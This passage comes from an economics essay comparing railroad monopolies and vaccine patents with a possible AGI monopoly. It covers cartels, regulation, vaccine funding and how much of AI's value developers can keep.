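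Boyer points out that early regulators worried more about the structure of rates than their level, although the textbook harm of monopoly is a high price. The structure matters because a merchant who pays more than a competitor in the next town can go out of business even while both rates are falling. Average freight revenue did fall, from about 0.94 cents per ton-mile in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900.

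### Rebates and pools

Railroads also gave secret refunds, called rebates, to large shippers. In 1885 a small Ohio line agreed to charge George Rice, an independent oil refiner, 35 cents a barrel and to charge Standard Oil 10 cents. It also agreed to pay Standard the extra 25 cents it collected on Rice's oil. Paying one customer out of a competitor's freight bill is harder to justify than an ordinary discount, which can reflect the lower cost of large, regular shipments. Secret discounts also often broke up agreements to keep rates high. Railroad favours like the one in Ohio helped Standard build its own monopoly, a harm that calculations of freight savings leave out.

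Where railroads did compete, price wars gave them a strong reason to form cartels. The best organised cartel was probably the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, founded in 1875. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how it gave each member a fixed share of the traffic on a route, based on what the member had carried before. Members deposited 20 per cent of their revenue in advance, and the cartel used the money to compensate those that had carried less than their share. A railroad that cut its rates to win customers would therefore have to hand over most of the extra revenue. The cartel put its own agents in stations to record traffic, and members refused to exchange freight with railroads that would not join.

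This cartel also made it easier to ship freight between the South and the rest of the country. Most southern track was five feet wide, about three inches wider than the standard elsewhere, so workers had to move freight between trains or change the wheels under each car. In 1886 the cartel's members narrowed 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. No railroad would have gained much by converting alone, but the cartel let its members agree on a date and recover the cost. Schumpeter's defenders could fairly cite this as an example of large firms planning ahead.

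Customers, however, received little of the saving. Gross found that railroads took traffic from steamships after the change, but prices did not fall and total shipments did not grow through 1890. In his model, competing carriers would have passed more of the saving on to customers. Several other regions had already converted to a common width, partly because lines were competing for through traffic, so a cartel wasn't the only way to get one.

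The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 and 1898 that railroad price-fixing agreements broke the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, but railroads could still merge or buy one another's shares. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

### From the Granger laws to the Hepburn Act

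States made the first serious attempts to control the railroads. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed laws that limited rates or set up commissions to do so. People called them the Granger laws after the Grange, a farmers' organisation, though merchants in towns that were losing trade also pushed for them. The Supreme Court upheld such regulation in 1877. By then several states had begun to weaken their laws, partly because railroads had stopped building, although a depression had also begun in 1873.

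Illinois tried to punish the Wabash for the Gilman and Peoria rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates on interstate shipments, such as these to New York. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act a few months later. It required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them, and banned rebates and pools. It also banned charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line, but only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules.

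For almost twenty years the commission could do little. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that it had no power to set rates. The Court also decided that competition at the more distant town could justify a higher charge for the shorter trip, which excused most of the cases people complained about. The Southern cartel replaced its pool with a system of fines and kept going. The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally let the commission set a maximum rate after a complaint. By the time Congress restored the rule on shorter trips in 1910, some farmers had waited more than thirty years for relief.

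The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation, because their own cartels kept failing and a commission could hold rates up for them. His best-known evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the ICC. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

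Olney's letter is good evidence that the ICC was weak in 1892, but weaker evidence that railroads had designed it. Many railroads wanted legal pooling most of all, and the 1887 act banned it. They did support a 1903 law against rebates, which had been costing them money, but most fought the Hepburn Act. In 1911 the ICC refused the large railroads a general rate increase. Another historian, Albro Martin, argued that such refusals deprived the railroads of investment before the First World War, which is nearly the opposite of capture.

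Kolko's account fits later decades better. Railroads lobbied to bring trucks under the ICC, and in 1935 Congress did so, protecting the railroads from their most dangerous new competitor. Many railroads were nonetheless bankrupt by the 1970s, which Choices attributes partly to new competition and partly to rules that made it hard for them to adapt. In 1980 Congress gave them back much of their freedom to set prices. The ICC was too weak at first, then arguably too strict, and later protective of the industry, so capture explains only part of its record.

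### Costs that the estimates leave out

Between 1850 and 1871 Congress granted railroads about 131 million acres, an area larger than California. It also lent government bonds to the companies building the first line to the Pacific. A land grant is mainly a transfer, so it doesn't by itself reduce net social benefit, and the government got cheaper transport in return. The harm came from what people did to get the subsidies and from the lines they built because of them.

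Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, interviews the historian Richard White, who calls the Pacific railroad laws "the worst acts that money can buy". Experienced eastern railroad managers had warned that there wasn't enough traffic to pay for the lines. White argues that the promoters got rich anyway by draining money from the companies and leaving the debts to investors. The insiders who ran the Union Pacific hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, at inflated prices and sold its shares cheaply to members of Congress. White also links the railroads' borrowing to the financial crashes of 1873 and the 1890s. No estimate of freight savings subtracts the cost of the depressions that followed, though it would be hard to say how much of that cost the railroads caused.

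Railroad work was extremely dangerous. According to the ICC, accidents killed about 2,450 railroad employees in the year to June 1890, or one in every 306. Among the men who worked on the trains, it was one in 105. Many died coupling cars by hand. Eli Janney had patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but most railroads didn't adopt one until after Congress required every company to in 1893. Monopoly probably had little to do with the problem, and competition would not have solved it as the law did, since a railroad in a price war had even less money for safety.

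The largest omission is the harm to Native peoples. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 promised that the government would "extinguish as rapidly as may be" Native title to the land the railroad needed. Soldiers protected the construction crews, and trains then brought settlers and hide hunters. By the mid-1880s hunters had almost wiped out the bison, on which many Plains nations depended for food. The economists Donna Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones found that people in these nations had been among the tallest in the world, but that this height advantage disappeared entirely among those born after the slaughter. Incomes in these nations are still about 25 per cent lower than in Native nations that never relied on bison.

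The estimates of the railroads' benefits leave all of this out. Those based on farmland values come closest to covering the land in question, but they show a gain where they should show a loss. When the government took land from a Native nation and a railroad made it worth farming, they include the higher land price but not the loss to the people who had lived there.

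## Vaccines: patents, public money and unequal access

A vaccine maker's control comes from patents, from know-how that the patents leave out, and from the small number of companies with approved factories. Distance protects it less than it protected railroads. A farm town often had only one railroad because a second track would not have paid for itself, but manufacturers can ship vaccines almost anywhere. Governments and aid agencies buy most childhood vaccines, so a seller with few rivals often has to bargain with a very large buyer. Governments also pay for much of the research.

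### Salk's vaccine and its successors

In April 1955 the journalist Edward R. Murrow asked Jonas Salk who owned the patent on his new polio vaccine. "There is no patent," Salk replied. "Could you patent the sun?" But the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that funded the work, had asked its lawyers about a patent, and they had concluded that the vaccine probably wasn't new enough to qualify.

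The foundation had already done most of what a patent is supposed to do. It used public donations to pay for Salk's research and a trial involving about 1.8 million children. It also ordered about $9 million worth of vaccine before the results were known, so manufacturers could start production without risking their own money. Several companies were selling the vaccine within weeks of the announcement. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

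The vaccine was hard to produce, even though manufacturers could use the recipe freely. In 1955 one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, failed to kill all the virus in some batches, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Few companies sold the vaccine, and prosecutors later charged five manufacturers with fixing the price, though a judge acquitted them.

Companies developing newer vaccines usually pay for their own large trials and factories, and count on patents to recover the cost. One example is the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. The American government was paying $137 a dose for it in 2019, according to Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*. Salk's case shows that a vaccine can do without a patent if somebody else covers the fixed costs, but not that Pfizer would have developed a pneumococcal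 vaccine on those terms, and no charity was offering to pay for one on the same scale.

### Lives saved since 1974

The World Health Organization (WHO) began a programme in 1974 to bring basic vaccines to every country. Shattock, Johnson and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* that vaccination against 14 diseases has since prevented 154 million deaths, 146 million of them among children under five. They combined 22 models of how diseases spread and kill, and compared deaths under actual vaccination with deaths if no vaccines had been given since 1974. By their estimate, vaccination accounts for 40 per cent of the fall in infant mortality.

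The 154 million estimate has no overall margin of error, because the researchers could not carry the uncertainty through all the models. Two narrower studies do give ranges. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* (the ten-pathogen study) estimates that vaccination prevented 37 million deaths (range 30 to 48 million) in 98 poorer countries between 2000 and 2019. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* gives 50 million (range 41 to 62 million) for the same years. The second figure is higher partly because it includes deaths that those vaccinations will prevent later. The 154 million leaves out smallpox, influenza and COVID-19, so it is probably not too high as a total for all vaccines.

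Patents can explain little of this total. Vaccines against measles, tetanus, whooping cough, tuberculosis and polio account for about 147 million of the 154 million deaths prevented, and all five existed by 1963. Any patents on the original versions would have run out by the early 1980s. The comparison is somewhat unfair to newer vaccines, which have had less time to save lives. The hepatitis B vaccine, for instance, mostly prevents deaths from liver disease that would occur decades after vaccination.

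But old, cheap vaccines didn't automatically reach poor children either. *The World of Immunization* reports that in 1980 only about 20 per cent of the world's children, and 5 per cent in the poorest countries, had received three doses of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Worldwide coverage reached 86 per cent by 2019, after governments and UNICEF had spent decades buying doses and organising clinics.

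### Did COVID-19 vaccines save 2.5 million lives or 20 million?

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported deaths. Because many countries record deaths badly, the study also made an estimate using excess mortality, meaning deaths above the normal number, and got 19.8 million. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the vaccines prevented only 2.5 million deaths over almost four years. A medical journal published the same headline figures in 2025, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

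| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths prevented | 14.4 million or 19.8 million | 2.5 million |
| Range | 13.7–15.9 million or 19.1–20.4 million | 1.4–4.0 million |
| Spread without vaccines | Same underlying transmission as each country actually had | 20% of vaccinated people infected by November 2021, everyone later |
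| Risk of death | Model fitted to reported or excess deaths | Mostly from surveys of past infection |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Counted | Not counted |

Ioannidis and his co-authors used simple multiplication. About 216 million people over 70 who lived outside care homes had a vaccine before they caught the virus. Suppose 20 per cent of them would otherwise have caught it by November 2021, 1.8 per cent of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented three-quarters of the deaths:

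216 million × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 ≈ 580,000

This is close to the 544,000 they report for the group. All the groups add up to about 1.1 million before the Omicron variant, less than a tenth of Watson's lower figure for almost the same months.

Watson and colleagues include people protected by other people's vaccinations, but this explains only part of the gap, since they attribute 79 per cent of their 19.8 million averted deaths to direct protection. The estimates differ more in how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of them would have died. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. This probably makes their estimate too high, because several countries lifted restrictions only after vaccinating most adults. Ioannidis and colleagues took their death rates mainly from rich countries and ignored vaccines' effects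 on transmission, so their estimate may well be too low. The pandemic's death toll is also uncertain. *Global Estimates of COVID‐19 Morbidity and Mortality* puts it at about 11 million, while Watson's model implies about 18 million by the end of 2021 alone.

The vaccines look like a good investment on either estimate of the years of life they saved. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing, making and delivering them at $79.4 billion and the benefits at $6.4 trillion to $64.3 trillion, depending mainly on the monetary value assigned to a life. The paper used Watson's model to estimate that the vaccines saved 353 million years of life, about 24 times the 14.8 million that Ioannidis and colleagues estimated. Dividing the lower valuation by 24 still leaves benefits of roughly $270 billion, more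 than three times the cost.

Public money paid for most of the investment in COVID-19 vaccines. Benjamin and colleagues count $13.2 billion in public and charitable funding for development, $42.7 billion in advance purchases, and $14.1 billion of the companies' own investment. Their total leaves out research done before 2020, much of which governments had also funded.

### Price and social value

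Speed matters so much in a pandemic that an extra vaccine factory can be worth far more to society than it earns. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month, twice the lost output alone. They estimated that enough capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course, while companies were charging between $6 and $40.

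The $5,800 is an average, and it exaggerates what another factory would have been worth, because the first doses go to the people most at risk. The value of additional capacity is a better guide to whether to build one. Castillo and colleagues estimate that capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $576 a course if it was ready in July 2021, and $989 if it was ready in April. Both figures are at least 14 times the highest price.

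Individual buyers would have paid something in between. Costa-Font, Rudisill and colleagues estimate in *Social v market value* that people in the United States, Britain, Spain and Italy were willing to pay $100 to $200 for a vaccine in July 2020. The comparison is rough, since all four countries are rich and Castillo's figures are for the world. It suggests that companies charged less than their customers would have paid, largely because governments were the buyers and high prices in a pandemic would have caused outrage. It also suggests that customers would have paid less than the vaccine was worth to society, because much of the benefit went to other people.

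A simple model shows how much a seller can lose this way. Suppose a disease costs each victim $200, and everyone has an even chance of catching it, so the expected loss is $100 a person. A company has a perfect vaccine that costs nothing to make. As more people take it, the disease spreads less, and the risk to everyone else falls in proportion. If a share v of the population is already immune, the next person will pay only 100 × (1 − v) dollars. The company's revenue per inhabitant is therefore

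v × 100 × (1 − v)

The company's revenue is largest when half the population takes the vaccine at a price of $50, which brings in $25 per inhabitant. The cost of the disease falls from $100 to $25 per inhabitant, so society avoids $75 of harm and the company receives a third of that. A vaccine that cost $40 per inhabitant to develop would have been well worth developing, but no company would have done it, even with a permanent patent. The company also has no reason to wipe out the disease, because nobody would pay for the vaccine once the disease was gone.

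A government could solve this by buying the vaccine for everyone, since it can count the benefit to the whole population. But once a company has built its factory, such a large buyer can force its price down, as city councils could with power companies. A company that expects to lose its bargaining power will build too little capacity, or never start. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, a later paper by Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), analyses it formally.

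The terms of a contract also affect how quickly vaccines arrive. If a government orders a billion courses at $20 each, the company earns $20 billion whether it delivers them in one year or two. A second factory would halve the wait, but the company would have to pay for it and would gain little. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend paying for production capacity rather than just doses. They were also advocates of this policy. One of them wrote in a 2021 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply*, that governments had spent perhaps $20 billion on vaccines, far less than the group had advised.

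### Waiting for doses

By December 2021, 69 per cent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4 per cent in low-income countries. COVAX, an international programme for sharing doses, had aimed to vaccinate 20 per cent of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of the year. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting this target would have prevented about 157,000 deaths, and that meeting the WHO's target of 40 per cent in every country would have prevented about 599,000. If their model overstates how many lives vaccines saved, these figures are probably too high as well.

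Patents were only one reason for the delay. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that rich countries bought most of the early supply in advance, and COVAX could not compete. These purchases got factories built quickly, but they also made poor countries wait longer for doses. COVAX had planned to rely heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which had a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, but India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 as its own cases rose sharply.

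In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to let countries suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. The United States backed the idea for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In June 2022, the WTO's members agreed to a much narrower measure that let developing countries authorise companies to make patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent, and export more of them, for five years. The agreement did not make companies share their know-how.

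Supporters of a waiver argued that taxpayers had already carried much of the risk, so companies had a weak claim to decide who could make the vaccines. Watson and colleagues want faster sharing of intellectual property in future, and Benjamin and colleagues think removing restrictions and spreading production to more countries may be the surest way to give everyone access. Opponents replied that shortages of factories, trained staff and ingredients limited production more than intellectual property did. *Common Demand vs. Limited Supply* reports that most countries still had no capacity to develop or produce vaccines in November 2021. Castillo and colleagues describe pressure on supplies of glass vials, bioreactors and the fatty particles used in some vaccines. A new factory might have taken these supplies from an existing one.

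Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no copy of its vaccine reached the market in 2021. This supports the opponents. Free licences to Bell's old patents had likewise been most useful to firms that could already make and sell products using them. But Moderna's promise is only a partial test, because it could end with the pandemic and so gave other firms little reason to build a factory. A lack of know-how also wasn't insurmountable. By early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company, had made small laboratory batches of a vaccine based on Moderna's without Moderna's help.

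A waiver in 2021 would therefore probably have added few doses that year. Governments had a better opportunity in 2020, when they could have required the companies they funded to train other manufacturers. AstraZeneca's licence to the Serum Institute shows that this could work, but one such partner wasn't enough, because India restricted exports. The WTO's compromise came too late to make much difference. By 2022, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*, production was no longer the main constraint, and poor countries' health systems were struggling to deliver the available doses.

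Suspending patents in one pandemic could also make companies invest less in the next. That is less likely when governments pay most of the cost, but companies still risked $14.1 billion of their own money.

### Paying for vaccines in advance

An advance market commitment is meant to keep the incentive of a patent without the high price. Before companies build their factories, donors promise to pay them a subsidy on top of the price of a vaccine for poor countries, and the companies agree to a low price cap in return. The promise makes it harder for buyers to push the price down later, and the cap stops a company from using its patent to overcharge.

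Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to try this with the pneumococcal vaccine in 2007. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, ran the programme from 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Donors expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that committed to supply part of that amount earned the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each began with 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the total, which entitled each of them to

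0.15 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

on top of the capped price. Linking the money to yearly supply gave the companies a reason to build larger factories. If the donors had simply paid a subsidy on each dose, a single supplier could have collected the whole fund slowly from a small one.

By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 countries were receiving the pneumococcal vaccine, a higher share than in the world as a whole. Over a similar period, Gavi bought the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, without an advance commitment. Kremer and colleagues compared the two and found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had caught up as slowly as it did for the rotavirus vaccine, about 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

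This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation, describes the method as a rough spreadsheet calculation. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the programme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They also cite an estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but that is the effect of the vaccine, not of the advance commitment. The programme provides little evidence about whether a commitment can bring about a new invention, since one pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale and versions suited to poor countries were in late trials.

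Some activists thought $3.50 was too generous. They may have been right, since both companies stayed in the programme after the price fell to $2.90, and the Serum Institute later offered its own version for about $2. But the donors didn't know in advance what price the companies would accept. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was at least a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though that threshold depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

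The patents stayed in force throughout, and companies kept charging much more in rich countries. A patent alone would have given companies little reason to build factories for children whose parents could not pay. Salk's vaccine had no patent, but a charity paid for the trial and the first orders. Vaccines therefore support exclusive rights as part of an arrangement where the public also pays for research, buys the doses and limits the price, but they are weak evidence for relying on a monopoly alone.

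## Who kept the gains, and could an AGI owner keep more?

Castillo and colleagues estimate that makers of COVID-19 vaccines received less than 1 per cent of what an average course was worth to society, even before subtracting costs. Boulton and Watt took a much larger share from their steam engines, typically a third of what the engines saved in coal. Economists call the share that an owner keeps as profit "appropriation". An AGI could be enormously valuable and still leave most people no better off if its owner kept nearly all the gains.

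### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known estimate of this share in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He calculated that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the social value of innovation in the American non-farm economy between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest.

When an invention makes production cheaper, the saving can go into lower prices or extra profit. Nordhaus compared the growth of productivity with the profits companies earned beyond a normal return on their capital. These profits were small, and his figures imply that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, with this share then shrinking by about 20 per cent a year as others caught up.

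A simplified illustration shows how the two numbers work together. Suppose a technology brings society the same benefit B every year forever, and r is the discount rate. The whole benefit is worth B/r today. If the owner starts with a share a of the yearly benefit, and that share erodes at a rate d, the owner's profits are worth aB/(r + d). Dividing one by the other gives

owner's share = a × r / (r + d)

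With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the results are:

| Illustration | First share (a) | Yearly erosion (d) | Owner's share of present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Nordhaus's figures | 7% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Small share, lasting control | 7% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Large share, quick erosion | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Large share, lasting control | 50% | 2% | 42% |

A first share of 50 per cent is plausible. In the earlier example of a monopolist charging 60, the firm makes 1,600 before development costs and its buyers gain 800, so the firm keeps two-thirds of the combined gain. Its long-run share depends on how soon a patent expires or a rival arrives. If neither ever happens, d is zero and the firm keeps two-thirds permanently.

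Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 per cent is an average for the whole economy, where most firms have competitors, so it can't show what a monopolist would keep. The average would be the same if owners had kept 44 per cent of the gains from 5 per cent of innovation by value and nothing from the rest. An AGI monopoly might belong with the 5 per cent. Railroads are a closer comparison, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figure for them is about 7 per cent, three times as high but still small.

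*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), a follow-up covering major industries, again found that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the gains. Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on investors who had missed this. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich at today's gold price, but the price will collapse once others learn how. The alchemist's fortune depends on keeping the method secret, as does an AGI developer's.

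### A monopoly with no deadweight loss

An owner could also keep more by charging each customer a different price. Take the same example, in which demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to make and development costs 1,000. Suppose the monopolist knows the most that every buyer would pay and charges exactly that. It will sell all 80 units that are worth more than they cost, since it can charge one buyer 90 and another 21. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. The firm makes

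½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200

or 2,200 after development costs. Society's net gain is therefore 2,200, exactly what it would be if the government paid for development and sold the product at 20. There is no deadweight loss. But the buyers' consumer surplus is zero, because each of them has paid everything the product was worth to them.

Perfect price discrimination has one advantage: it can make a worthwhile invention profitable when a single price would not. An invention that cost 2,500 to develop would be worth having, but a monopolist charging a single price would earn only 1,600 from it and would not try. A monopolist that could charge each buyer the most they would pay would develop it, and buyers would be no worse off than without it. They would share in the gain only if they owned some of the company or if a government taxed it.

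No real company has come close to this. It would have to know what each customer could afford, stop customers from reselling to one another, and have no rival that customers could switch to. Railroads did this crudely when they charged shippers in Gilman more than shippers in Peoria. An AGI that handled a business customer's accounts, correspondence and planning would have far more information about what its help was worth than any railroad had about a farmer's crop.

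### Why past owners left so much to their customers

Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that owners of earlier technologies could not take their customers' gains, but that AI companies may be able to. After the railroad, electricity and telecom booms, investors lost heavily and a few firms ended up in control, but the public still benefited. A farmer in Iowa who used the railroad to specialise in a more profitable crop kept the extra income. Web companies in the 2000s paid ordinary bandwidth prices to use fibre-optic cable from the 1990s, even though WorldCom, one of the carriers, went bankrupt in 2002.

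He gives three reasons and thinks none of them holds for AI. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word.

| Limit on the owner | Railroads, utilities and telecom carriers | AI providers, in Kshirsagar's account |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Regulators eventually capped what railroads and utilities could charge | Nobody caps the price of a token |
| Information | They knew how much a customer used, but little about which uses paid | They can see which applications are growing |
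| Entry | They could not easily run farms, factories or websites | They already sell software that competes with their customers' |

The price cap explains less of the history than he suggests. The 7 per cent estimate for railroad owners is for 1890, when, as he admits, the federal rules still had little force. Competition on the main routes and the railroads' ignorance of each farmer's profits must have done much to limit the owners' share.

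An uncapped price also doesn't give an AI company a share of its customers' profits. If every customer pays the same for a million tokens, a start-up that turns them into $1,000 of revenue pays no more than one that turns them into $20. A monopolist could raise the price for both, but it would lose the second. It would need to charge them different prices to take most of the gain from each. Some bargaining over price already happens. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers lower rates to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. But a company offers such discounts because its customers could go elsewhere.

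Kshirsagar's point about information is stronger. He contrasts AI with ordinary cloud computing. When Netflix rented Amazon's servers, its own programs still did the work that made it valuable, but a firm that builds a legal research tool on someone else's AI model relies on that model for much of the reasoning. A contract can forbid the model's owner to read the firm's requests, but the owner has to count tokens to bill its customers, so it will always know which of them are growing quickly. Kshirsagar gives no example of an AI company using this knowledge against a customer. Still, an owner might not need to know much about a customer's business to harm it, just as the Ohio railroad that favoured Standard Oil over its rival didn't need to know much about refining.

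The barrier to entering customers' businesses was partly legal. For instance, a court order kept Bell out of the computer business after 1956. Microsoft and Google face no such order, and they sell office software alongside AI models. OpenAI supplies models to Cursor, a programming tool that competes with its own. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor and then reversed the decision, while it was losing ground to Anthropic among business customers. A company without a rival would have had less reason to reconsider.

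AGI would weaken this barrier further. A railroad company that wanted to farm had to learn farming, but an AGI could by definition already do most of its customers' intellectual work. Its owner could enter software, consulting or design almost at once. Hospitals and steelworks would be harder to enter because they also need licences, buildings and equipment.

Kshirsagar describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of the cloud companies that supply their computing power, Microsoft and Amazon respectively, but this part of his case is out of date. Kahn reports that Anthropic has now pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has also expanded its dealings with Amazon. A developer with several suppliers can bargain better, although it still has to pay them.

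### Chips that wear out

Railroad track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and power stations lasted for forty or fifty years. When their owners went bankrupt, someone else could buy the assets cheaply and keep serving customers. Kshirsagar estimates that an AI chip is useful for only one to three years, because heavy use wears it out and newer chips are much better. If the AI boom collapsed, he argues, the public would be left with warehouses of nearly worthless equipment, and only the richest cloud companies could afford to replace it.

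The current market doesn't support the idea that older computing power is worthless. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in November 2026. Anthropic told investors that computing power on short contracts costs it significantly more than power it books for years ahead. In a shortage like this, companies have good reason to keep old chips running. But Kshirsagar's prediction is about a crash, when the shortage would end, so it remains untested. Better software could raise or lower the value of old chips, because it lets each chip do more work but also reduces the number of chips needed.

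A model's trained parameters never wear out, and anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Kshirsagar therefore makes an exception for open-weight models. If they stay good enough, they could be the equivalent of the track and cable that earlier booms left behind, and in the meantime they could prevent AI companies from taking too much of the gains.

How much the owner of the best AI system can charge depends on how far the system is ahead of the alternatives. Suppose it does a job worth $100 to a customer. A free open-weight model does the job less well, so its result is worth $80, and it costs $5 to run. The customer can gain $75 from the open model, so they would pay at most $25 for the best system. If the open model's result were worth only $30, the customer would gain $25 from it and would pay up to $75 for the best system.

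Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because leading developers are also making any given level of performance cheaper to run. In Tabarrok's example, if an open model costs $5 to use and a leading developer can match it for $1, the developer can charge just under $5 and keep the customer. This makes it harder to profit from open models, but the customer still pays less than $5. An open model can therefore hold prices down even if hardly anyone uses it.

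In 2025, open models that could run on a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best systems, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. With a lag that short, the owner of the best system can charge high prices only briefly. Open models would no longer protect buyers from high prices if one company's AGI could do valuable work that no open model could do, or if developers stopped publishing their models' parameters.

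### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

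Other estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. All of these falls are much faster than the fall in electricity prices under either competition or regulation.

The price of a given level of performance drops by 66 per cent a quarter when that level is new, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors and better technology bring the price down. In terms of the formula, the owner's share would erode much faster than Nordhaus's 20 per cent a year.

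But a falling price alone doesn't show that buyers are getting a larger share of the gains. If a task costs $10 to perform and sells for $20, and a year later costs $1 and sells for $2, the seller keeps half the price both times. Monopolists cut prices too, as the aluminium monopoly did. The size of the fall is better evidence. With the straight-line demand used above, a monopolist whose production cost dropped from 20 to zero would lower its price only from 60 to 50. A 13-fold fall in one year looks more like competition, although a monopolist might also cut its price that much if customers would buy far more at lower prices.

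Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that investors are paying for some of the fall in price, because AI companies can sell below cost while they have money to lose. Another reader noted that using AI for real work also means paying for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs are probably falling much more slowly than the price of answering a test question.

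### What users would need to be paid

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure consumer surplus directly. In March 2026 they asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share of people who refused at each amount, the researchers worked out that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying by the number of users gives

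$124.50 × 12 months × 115 million users ≈ $172 billion a year

The same method had given $116 billion in July 2025. For comparison, they cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025. Collis had earlier calculated that American consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains in 2024. If these figures are right, AI companies are leaving most of the value to their users, much as Nordhaus would have expected.

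The $172 billion depends heavily on the 12 per cent of users who refused to give up chatbots even for $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes about $60 of the $124.50 average, although half of all users would have given up chatbots for about $11. The total is too high if some of the 12 per cent refused because they disliked the question or because nobody was really going to pay them, and too low if they would have held out for $2,000.

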